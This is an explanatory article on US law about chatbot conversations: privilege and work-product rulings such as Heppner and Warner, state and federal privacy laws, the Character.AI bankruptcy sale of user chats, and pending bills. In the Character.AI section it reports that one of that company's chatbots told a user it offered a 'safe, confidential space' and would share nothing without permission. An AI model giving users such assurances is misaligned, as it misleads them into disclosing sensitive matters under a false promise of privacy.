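No, conversations with a chatbot are not privileged in US courts. Privilege usually lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of evidence, and lets a patient do the same with a licensed therapist. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to apply attorney-client privilege to a defendant's conversations with Claude. People preparing for a lawsuit may still have some protection under a separate rule, the work-product doctrine, especially if they don't have a lawyer.

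### Privilege, work product and privacy

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If the warehouse worker emailed a lawyer to ask whether she could sue, her employer couldn't make either of them hand over the email. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so she would still have to say under oath when her fingers went numb. She could lose the privilege by showing the email to an outsider.

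The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), partly so that lawyers could prepare a case without their opponents copying the work. An opponent can sometimes overcome the protection by showing a substantial need, but courts guard opinions and legal theories more closely. The protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because sharing the material with an outsider usually waives it only if an opponent is then likely to see the material.

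Privacy law governs how someone may obtain a record, while privilege can keep the record out of evidence even if it was obtained lawfully. Police with a warrant can seize a diary, and prosecutors can read it to a jury. If the police also find a letter to a lawyer, prosecutors generally can't use it, even though the search was lawful. So even if courts decide that police need a warrant for chat logs, prosecutors could still use the logs at trial.

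### The 31 documents in *Heppner*

In 2025, Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial services company GWG Holdings, learned that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without consulting his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on the facts, the law and the arguments he might make in his defense. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them.

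FBI agents arrested Heppner that November and searched his home under a warrant, seizing documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded his conversations with Claude, and claimed these were privileged. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled on the claim. The agents had obtained the documents without Anthropic's help, and Heppner's lawyers didn't challenge the warrant.

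Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He knew of no earlier decision on the question.

Rakoff first found that the documents were not communications with a lawyer, because Claude isn't one, and said that this alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude with using an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase from Robbins' *Against an AI Privilege*. His answer is correct but incomplete, because a client who drafts a letter to her lawyer in Google Docs doesn't lose her privilege by doing so.

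Rakoff also found that the conversations weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used this data for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The policy allowed disclosure in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff cited the February 2025 version. Anthropic asked consumers generally for permission to train on their chats later that year, and he didn't discuss which setting Heppner had chosen.

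Rakoff thought the third point, whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, was a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but they admitted they hadn't told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but giving a lawyer an unprivileged document doesn't make it privileged.

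A footnote in the opinion may matter more to ordinary clients. In it, Rakoff wrote that even if some of the information from Heppner's lawyers had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude. If the worker hired a lawyer and pasted the lawyer's advice into ChatGPT for a plain-English explanation, her employer could use this reasoning to demand the advice.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. The documents influenced the lawyers' strategy later, but they did not reveal that strategy when Heppner wrote them. Heppner also relied on a federal rule under which a defendant doesn't have to give prosecutors his own defense papers before trial. Rakoff held that the rule didn't apply because agents had seized the papers in a search.

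Rakoff suggested that the documents could still cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*. A jury convicted Heppner in May. *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, a summary of the trial by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes backdated documents and falsified minutes but doesn't mention Claude. Heppner was still awaiting sentence on October 22, as Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*.

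### The privacy policy and the email test

If a provider's right to read and disclose messages destroyed confidentiality, very little email between lawyers and clients would be privileged. Google can open Gmail messages in some cases, and for years it scanned them for advertising. During those years, courts still generally accepted that clients' Gmail messages to their lawyers were confidential. The American Bar Association had advised in 1999 that lawyers could normally use unencrypted email with clients.

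Under a New York statute, a privileged message doesn't lose its protection just because it is electronic or because the people who deliver it could read it. Rakoff was applying federal privilege law, so the statute didn't bind him.

Courts are less forgiving when an employer owns the email system. In 2005, a New York bankruptcy court listed factors that judges have often used since, including whether the employer monitors messages and whether employees know it does. A policy that reserves a right of access can therefore count against a user, but judges usually also look at how the system works in practice.

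Email differs from a chatbot because the lawyer, not the email provider, answers the client. Legal research services such as Westlaw and Lexis are more like chatbots, because the company that receives the query also supplies the answer. A lawyer's searches can reveal a good deal about a case, yet courts did not treat them as waiving privilege merely because another company processed them, according to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026).

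Rakoff could have rejected the privilege claim because Claude isn't a lawyer, so his result doesn't depend on the privacy policy. But the policy is a weak reason by itself, and it matters most for the footnote on waiver. A client could fairly ask why she would lose the privilege by pasting her lawyer's advice into Claude but keep it by storing the same advice in Gmail.

### *Warner* and the later rulings

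Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti issued the *Warner* ruling in Michigan the same day Rakoff ruled from the bench. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, had objected that the defendants "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. Patti agreed and treated her ChatGPT logs as opinion work product, the kind with the strongest protection.

Patti wrote that using ChatGPT didn't waive that protection, because AI programs "are tools, not persons", in a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. If uploading text to one counted as a waiver, he added, work-product protection would disappear from "nearly every modern drafting environment". He also refused the request because the defendants had filed it after the discovery deadline, as The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege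 Debate* points out.

Other trial judges have since had to choose between the two approaches:

| Case in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Did the court protect the material? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, February | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No |
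| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, except the name of the AI tool |
| *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Texas Business Court, June | A party to the case | Yes |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | Defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, Massachusetts state court, reported in August | Girlfriend of a plaintiff who had lawyers | No |
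| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, federal court in Florida, October | Defendant | Only if he justifies it document by document |

Whether a person has a lawyer explains much of the split, as Gregg and Clinton (2026) argue in *AI Discovery After Heppner*. They quote the Colorado court, which described a self-represented litigant as "simultaneously the party and the advocate". Her notes on the case are therefore also her advocate's notes.

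Judge Debra Squires-Lee made the same distinction in *Shealy*. The plaintiff, who was in a dispute over a $2 million loan, had emailed the loan documents to his girlfriend. She ran them through ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply to the other side, without his lawyers' involvement. The judge held that neither her prompts nor ChatGPT's answers were work product unless a lawyer had directed the work, according to *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend* (Berkman, 2026).

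Squires-Lee also called AI "a tool not a person", but as a reason to deny protection. She reasoned that a tool has no opinions or legal theories, so its output can't be opinion work product (Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*). Patti had used the same idea to show that Warner hadn't disclosed her work to anyone. The two arguments are compatible, but Squires-Lee overlooks how much an answer can reveal about the question. An opponent who read a draft explaining away a missed payment would learn what the borrower was worried about.

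The federal civil rule gives little support for requiring a lawyer's involvement. It protects material prepared for litigation "by or for" a party or its representative, and since 1970 it has expressly covered parties as well as their lawyers. The Colorado court relied on this history, according to ACEDS's *AI Work Product and the Protective Order Problem*. Crowell reports that in October the Florida court likewise held that a party could claim protection without a lawyer's direction. But the court refused to protect the defendant's AI conversations as a group, and required evidence that he had prepared each document for litigation.

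*Heppner* was a criminal case, so the civil rule didn't govern it. That difference may not reconcile the decisions, because Rakoff also rejected the reasoning of an earlier civil case in his own court. If the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, as he thinks it does, it makes sense to give Heppner less protection than Warner, because he could have discussed his defense with his lawyers in private and she had no lawyer. But the civil rule's wording favors the Florida court's approach, at least in civil suits.

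*Warner* probably wouldn't protect the worker's original chat. But if she later sued without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to draft her court papers, she could rely on *Warner* to protect those chats.

### Would a lawyer's instructions or a business account help?

A lawyer's instructions would help a claim of privilege most. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional assisting them. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances. The same court later refused to extend it to an investment banker whose advice the lawyer had merely found useful. Telling a client to "try ChatGPT" may therefore not be enough. The claim would be stronger if the lawyer gave the client a confidential tool and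 a specific task that helped the lawyer give legal advice.

A business account mainly helps with confidentiality. *AI Privilege Waivers* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) recommends accounts whose contracts forbid training on customers' data and limit the provider's access to it. It describes opting out of training on a consumer account as a good starting point, but the provider may still be allowed to disclose the chats for other reasons.

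The National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either would change the analysis. This is too optimistic about business accounts, because Rakoff considered the fact that Claude isn't a lawyer enough to decide the privilege claim, and a better contract wouldn't change that fact. Such a contract would be more useful to a client who already has privileged advice and wants to summarize it with Claude without losing the privilege.

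A work account would be the worst place for the worker to prepare a case against her employer, because the employer's administrators could read her chats. Gregg and Clinton think the law is unsettled on AI material from people who have lawyers. Richard Kim challenged the warrant for his ChatGPT records, but the judge left his privilege claims for later, so the challenge didn't settle the question either.

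### Why the therapist's privilege doesn't cover a chatbot

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal privilege protects confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient during diagnosis or treatment. The case involved a police officer who had about 50 counseling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker after she shot and killed a man. The man's family sued the officer and wanted the social worker's notes.

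The Court reasoned that therapy works only if patients can speak freely. Without a privilege, many would say less, so courts would gain little evidence by forcing therapists to testify. All 50 states already had some version of the privilege. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that people had long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege.

For legal purposes, a chatbot is closer to a bartender than to a lawyer or therapist. It has no professional license and owes no professional duty of secrecy. Robbins adds that it can't exercise clinical judgment or step in during an emergency, and that there is no body of evidence linking confidentiality to good results for chatbots, as there was for therapy. He argues that because the law protects relationships rather than functions, conversations with a chatbot wouldn't be protected even if it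 used the same techniques as a therapist.

In 2001, the federal appeals court for the western states extended the privilege to unlicensed counselors in an employee assistance program. But the counselors were people working in a confidential program that could refer employees to therapists, so the case would help a chatbot user only a little.

*Jaffee* contains one good argument in these users' favor. The Court extended the privilege to social workers partly because they often treat people who can't afford a psychiatrist. Many people turn to chatbots for the same reason.

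This privilege wouldn't cover the worker's question about her fingers anyway, because it wasn't therapy. Federal courts generally don't recognize a doctor-patient privilege, though most states do. If she sued over the injury, she would usually have to disclose relevant medical records even where that privilege applied.

### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July, he told the podcaster Theo Von that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist and life coach, and that what they tell it should be as protected as what they would tell a therapist. In September, he accepted that there should be exceptions, such as threats to someone's life.

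A privilege would also benefit OpenAI. It could have given the company a strong reason to withhold many of the 20 million conversations it had to produce in the copyright case. OpenAI's interests may therefore differ from its users' interests in some lawsuits, though that doesn't make Altman's argument wrong.

Arizona came closest to trying a privilege for chatbot conversations. The only rule in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a conversation with "an artificial intelligence" privileged whenever the same request for advice to "a human professional" would have been. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the state's existing privileges for conversations with lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioral health professionals.

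The sponsor, Republican representative Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to describe all the facts, including what they may have done wrong, to get good medical or legal advice. He wanted courts to work out the details, according to *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026). The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on February 23, six days after Rakoff published his opinion. A Senate committee held it without a vote on March 11, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from June 14.

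The bill left courts to define artificial intelligence and to decide whether a user would lose the privilege by agreeing to a policy that let the company read her chats. It also wouldn't have helped someone like Heppner, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules in federal criminal cases.

Another difficulty is that a judge would have to divide up the worker's chat. Her question about her fingers resembles one for a doctor, her question about complaining resembles one for a lawyer, and her remarks about her supervisor might be for neither. Robbins considers such sorting unworkable across billions of conversations. He also expects people to put damaging material into a chatbot so they can claim it is privileged.

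His main objection is that privileges hide relevant evidence, so courts should create them only when secrecy is necessary to sustain a valuable human relationship. People already tell chatbots sensitive things without a privilege. He also warns that companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" while using the privilege to keep courts and regulators from examining their products. Families who sue a chatbot company over a death, for example, rely on chat logs to show what the chatbot told their relative.

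Supporters could reply that the privilege should belong to the user, as it does to clients and patients, so the company couldn't use it against her or, normally, her family. They could also say that people speak freely now only because they don't know that the police can demand their chats, as DuckDuckGo's survey suggested. That point weakens the claim that users need a privilege before they will talk, but it makes using their words against them seem less fair.

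Robbins instead wants legislatures to limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and how they use them, and to require a judge's supervision before disclosure. Judges could protect users further by limiting who sees the chats in a lawsuit. These measures would suit many users better than a privilege, which does nothing about training, advertising or data breaches. But they wouldn't necessarily stop an employer's lawyers from demanding the copy of a chat on a worker's phone and using it against her at trial.

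A more modest reform would extend New York's email rule to chatbots. Using a chatbot would not create a privilege, but it would not destroy an existing privilege merely because the provider could read the text. Heppner's reports would probably still have been evidence. But the worker could ask ChatGPT to explain her lawyer's letter without giving her employer a claim to read it.

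## Which US privacy laws limit what the companies may do with conversations?

No single US privacy law covers all chatbot conversations, so a user's protection depends on where they live, how old they are and what the company has promised them. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would not normally protect the warehouse worker's question about her numb fingers, but a Washington State law on health data probably would if she lived there. Unlike privilege, these laws mostly limit what the companies themselves do with chats, such as training on them, using them to choose ads or selling them.

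| Law | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | Does it protect the worker's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Insurers, most health care providers and their contractors | US health department, state attorneys general | No, if she uses a consumer chatbot |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Federal Trade Commission | Only against unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Services aimed at children under 13, or that know they have such users | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | No, because she is an adult |
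| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses and those with data on many people | State privacy agency, attorney general, and users after some data breaches | Yes, if she lives in California |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Almost any business handling consumers' health data | Attorney general, users | Yes, if she lives in Washington |
| Wiretap laws | Anyone who intercepts a communication | Prosecutors, users | Probably not, if only OpenAI receives it |

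### HIPAA and the clinic's copy

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it, not on how private it is. The organizations HIPAA covers may generally use or disclose a patient's information without her authorization only for purposes the rules allow, such as treatment and billing.

If the worker's clinic uses an AI model to summarize a nurse's note about her fingers, the clinic needs a contract requiring the model's provider to protect the information too. But OpenAI isn't working for a clinic when she uses her own ChatGPT account. If she uploads a doctor's letter there, HIPAA doesn't protect OpenAI's copy, though it still protects the clinic's.

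Patients can't sue under HIPAA even when it applies. They can complain to the US health department, which can fine the organization responsible.

### The FTC and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If OpenAI secretly kept chats it had promised to delete, the FTC could treat this as deception, even if no other law required OpenAI to delete them. In 2023, the online counseling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health information private but shared it with Facebook and others for advertising.

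The FTC has a harder time proving deception by a company that promises little. Meta, for example, says it decides case by case how long it needs information, a promise that would be difficult to break. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company violates it. Users can't sue under the FTC Act, though many states have consumer protection laws that let them bring similar claims.

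A separate FTC rule requires some companies not covered by HIPAA to notify people if the companies disclose their health records without permission, and it allows fines for a first violation. The rule covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources, so it is more likely to apply to a chatbot connected to a user's medical records and fitness tracker than to one that only answered a question about numb fingers.

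### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, but it does not protect teenagers. A service aimed at a general audience needs this consent only if it actually knows the user is under 13, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

The closest precedent for chatbots is a 2023 case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. In 2025, the FTC updated its COPPA rule to forbid companies from keeping children's information indefinitely, and said that they need separate parental consent to give it to others for training AI.

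### California and other states

If the worker lived in California, the California Consumer Privacy Act would let her ask OpenAI what information it has about her, have it deleted with some exceptions, and forbid its sale. But the Act doesn't generally require a company to get an adult's consent before training on her chats.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives extra protection to sensitive information, including information about health. California residents can tell OpenAI to use such information only for limited purposes, but this right applies only if the company uses it to infer things about them. A saved note that a user has a hand problem looks like an inference, but merely storing a chat log may not involve one.

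The Act also counts the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. An email to her sister about her fingers would count as sensitive while Google held it. The Act doesn't list chatbot conversations, and even if they counted as messages, OpenAI could argue that it was the intended recipient, as it could under the Stored Communications Act.

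Since 2025, California's privacy law has also covered personal information inside an AI system if the system can output it. A user might therefore demand that a company remove her information from a model, though no one has a cheap and reliable way to do that.

About 20 states now have broad consumer privacy laws, and many of them require consent before a company processes sensitive data. The definition of sensitive data varies by state. Virginia's law protects data revealing a health "diagnosis", while Connecticut's also covers a "condition". The worker has a symptom but no diagnosis, so Virginia's law might not treat her question as sensitive. Maryland goes further than most states by banning the sale of sensitive data. Outside California, users generally can't sue under these laws.

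### Washington's health data law

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Its definition of health data includes symptoms, so a user's mention of numb fingers should count. The Act applies to companies of any size.

Without consent, a business may collect only the health data it needs to provide what the consumer asked for. It needs consent to collect data for other purposes, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorization to sell it. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

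This is a problem for companies that train on chats by default. ChatGPT has to process the worker's symptom to answer her, but OpenAI doesn't have to train a future model on it. She could therefore argue that OpenAI needs her consent before training on it, and that an opt-out setting isn't enough. OpenAI might again reply that improving the model is part of the service. It might also say that it trains on de-identified text, which the Act doesn't cover, but that argument is weaker if the text could still identify her.

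Users can sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act, but only through the state's general consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their "business or property". Embarrassment alone may not qualify, so the Act may be easier for the attorney general to enforce than for users.

### Wiretap claims and the party defense

The federal Wiretap Act and similar state laws forbid intercepting the content of a communication. Lawyers have begun using them in lawsuits over chatbots, mostly ones on ordinary business websites. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 such cases filed in 2025, up from two in 2021. Defendants in the 2025 cases included health care companies, insurers and universities. California's law is especially attractive to plaintiffs because it allows $5,000 per violation, so a class of 100,000 people could claim $500 million.

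Suppose the worker described her fingers to a chatbot on a clinic's website, and an outside company ran the software. The clinic could argue that it was a party to the conversation and so couldn't have eavesdropped on it. The outside company would have to show that it acted only as the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder.

Courts disagree about when that defense works. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google over its software that handled or monitored their calls. A federal judge in California let the case continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. Other judges have asked whether a company actually used the conversations for its own purposes.

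The defense is much stronger for OpenAI when someone writes to ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI receives the message and its model answers, than for a company that secretly gets a copy. *Couture v. OpenAI*, which alleges that tracking code sent users' queries to Meta and Google, therefore fits wiretap law better than a complaint that OpenAI stored its own users' chats. Federal law usually lets one party consent to an interception, so OpenAI could argue that it gave permission. California generally requires everyone's consent, so what users agreed to matters more there.

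### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which have presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company wanted to sell its assets, including users' conversations. Some of those conversations were about mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

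US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy prohibits it. The sale must either be consistent with the policy or go before a judge, who considers it after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on customers' privacy, is appointed. But the rule applies to the policy in effect when the company files for bankruptcy, so a company can weaken its promises before filing.

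Character.AI's policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company had updated the policy on July 1, while already looking for a buyer. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted to know what earlier versions had contained. It also quoted one of the company's chatbots, which had told a user that it offered a "safe, confidential space" and wouldn't share anything without permission.

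The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. On October 30, the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, Nguyen (2026) reported for Oregon's Justice Department in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The ombudsman advises the judge but can't block a sale.

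Attorneys general from 40 jurisdictions had asked for nine conditions on the use of Character.AI's user data. The company's draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On November 14, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated only the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data, at $10 million. The judge made Character.AI disclose that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

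By then, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. They said it included conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to users registered as minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The data also included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged, and each chat was linked to a profile (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)).

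Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the attorneys general accused the company of breaking a promise never to sell users' data. Character.AI may have a technical defense, because California's privacy act doesn't count a transfer of data as a "sale" when a buyer takes over a bankrupt business and uses the data consistently with the law. But few users would have understood the promise to allow such a transfer, and the FTC judges deception by what a reasonable consumer would think.

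Oregon's attorney general also warned that the buyer would have no obligation to honor requests to delete data (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). This seems too sweeping, because a buyer with millions of accounts would presumably have to comply with state privacy laws, including California's right to deletion. But users in states without such a law would depend on the sale terms and the buyer's policy.

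Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Character.AI denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was selling to a "data buyer". It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories. The buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims.

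The promise about minors is an improvement, but the accounts of children who gave a false age may still be transferred. The sale also includes the AI models, which may have been trained on minors' conversations. Kentucky has alleged that Character.AI used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model and failed to get parental consent for children under 13 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

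The states asked the court to exclude some sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. They cited FTC orders that had made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with information from children under 13 who used its Kurbo program. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. Excluding the models would protect children better than deleting only their chats, but it could leave the company with much less to sell and its creditors with less money.

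If the worker had asked a "doctor" on Character.AI about her fingers, the new owner would get her chat in the sale without anyone asking her first. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. That would be a sensible rule for old conversations, since a user who wants to keep her account can easily agree.

Judge Brendan Shannon still had to approve the sale when the company announced the result on December 2. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around December 31.

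### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on chatbot privacy. Any it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), H.R. 9619, would protect the worker most because it covers adults. Companies could not sell her chats or use them to choose ads, and would need her clear consent to train on them. They would have to delete the chats if she asked, and could not keep them for more than five years unless the law required it. The five-year limit has no exception for users who want to keep their history, so they could lose conversations they value.

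The FTC, state attorneys general and injured users could sue. A court could award a user up to $10,000 for each violation of the privacy rules, or more if the company acted knowingly.

The bill would also bar the government from compelling a company to hand over chat logs without a warrant issued under section 2518 of the federal criminal code, the Wiretap Act's procedure for listening to conversations as they happen. This requires more than an ordinary warrant does, since investigators must normally show that other methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. The drafters may have wanted this stricter test, but the choice is odd because the procedure doesn't fit chats that a company has already stored.

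The bill restricts what the government may compel, so a company could still report a user voluntarily. It also wouldn't protect the copy on the worker's phone. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model for the bill, overstates the bill's reach by saying it would stop companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant.

Another provision would bar companies from telling users that their chats are confidential. This could prevent assurances like the one Character.AI's chatbot gave, but it might also stop a company from accurately describing a service designed so that the company can't read the conversations.

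Representative Valerie Foushee introduced the bill on July 9 with the support of Representative Greg Casar, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (wtfvote.us, 2026) lists no later action.

Two Senate bills focus on minors. Senator Ed Markey's substitute text for one of them, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (S. 4199), would ban advertising to users under 18 and stop companies from training on their data, except to find and address risks to users. By default, a chatbot could use only what a minor had written in the current session, which would end after 12 hours without a message or after three days in total. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

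Markey's text may be too strict in one respect. It lets companies process minors' messages to address risks to "users", but doesn't mention risks to anyone else. Read literally, this could make it harder to investigate a teenager's threat against a classmate who doesn't use the chatbot.

The *CHATBOT Act* (S. 4407), a Senate Commerce Committee bill introduced by Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require family accounts for children under 13 and parental consent before any minor could open an account. It would also ban the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising. Parents would get tools to monitor how their children use chatbots, so a teenager on a family account could have more privacy from advertisers but less from their parents, and might be afraid to ask for advice about abuse by a parent.

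### What state chatbot laws cover

States have mostly regulated what chatbots say, not what companies do with the conversations. By March 18, 2026, Washington had enacted a chatbot law that year, HB 2225, and Oregon's legislature had passed another, SB 1546, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Both require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and include measures on self-harm and emotional manipulation. The tracker doesn't list either as limiting training on chats or the sharing of chat logs. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, also focuses on disclosure and safety.

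Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, is an exception. It restricts advertising and the sharing of users' conversations, but it covers only mental health chatbots, so it wouldn't protect a question about numb fingers typed into ChatGPT. Two Hawaii bills that would limit sharing chat logs for advertising had passed one chamber by mid-March.

More states have started to consider such limits. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists data protection as one of six common themes in the 98 chatbot bills the organization was tracking in 34 states. A Maryland bill, for example, would restrict how companies collect and share what users type. A Utah bill that would have limited the use of minors' data for training and advertising had already stalled.

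### A chatbot statute or existing law?

Supporters of a dedicated statute can point out that existing law treats the same conversation unevenly. HIPAA protects the worker's question at her clinic, and state law adds protection if she lives in Washington. If she lives in a state without a privacy law, she may have only the company's promises. A federal statute could give everyone the same minimum rights. It could also require consent for training, which the FTC can't easily do by enforcing companies' own promises.

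The case for relying on existing law is that much of it already applies to chatbots. The FTC doesn't need a new statute to punish a company that lies about deleting chats, and courts are applying wiretap laws to AI software. A chatbot statute also has to define a chatbot, and the Future of Privacy Forum found 11 approaches to doing so in state bills. Some could cover tutoring tools or leave out customer service programs that also hold personal conversations.

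A broad federal privacy law would avoid that problem. The worker could type her question into a search engine or a health app instead, and there is little reason to protect it less there than in ChatGPT. But Congress has debated broad privacy laws for years without passing one, so a narrower bill may have a better chance.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Baker Botts notes that the order exempts child safety laws and can't override state law by itself. State rules that protect adults' chats aren't exempt, so they may be easier to challenge.

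The best parts of the People-First Chatbot Act are its rules on training, advertising, sale and deletion, because they address practices that users can't easily detect or prevent. But the bill also makes companies liable for injuries caused by their chatbots even if they took reasonable care. That is a much larger change than protecting privacy requires, and it gives companies another reason to fight the whole bill. A separate privacy bill would be easier to defend, especially if it replaced the wiretap procedure with an ordinary warrant and let users keep their chats for more than five years if they wanted to.

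## Are users in Europe and elsewhere better protected?

European users have more control than most Americans over what AI companies do with their chats, but they aren't much better protected from governments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone in the EU rights that Americans have only in some states. But regulators have been slow to enforce it against chatbot companies, and a court annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI. Since August 2026, European police have had a faster way to demand data from companies in other EU countries.

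### What the GDPR gives a chatbot user

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to almost any organization that handles personal data, including US companies that offer services to people in the EU. If the warehouse worker lived in Lyon, OpenAI would need a legal basis for each use of her chat, such as her consent, a contract with her or its own "legitimate interests".

OpenAI's contract with the user lets it process an ordinary question in order to answer it. For training, OpenAI has relied on another legal basis, legitimate interests, which doesn't require the user's consent. But OpenAI must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that AI developers can use this basis but left regulators to judge each case. In May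 2025, a German appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. Training on private chats is harder to justify, because users never meant to publish them.

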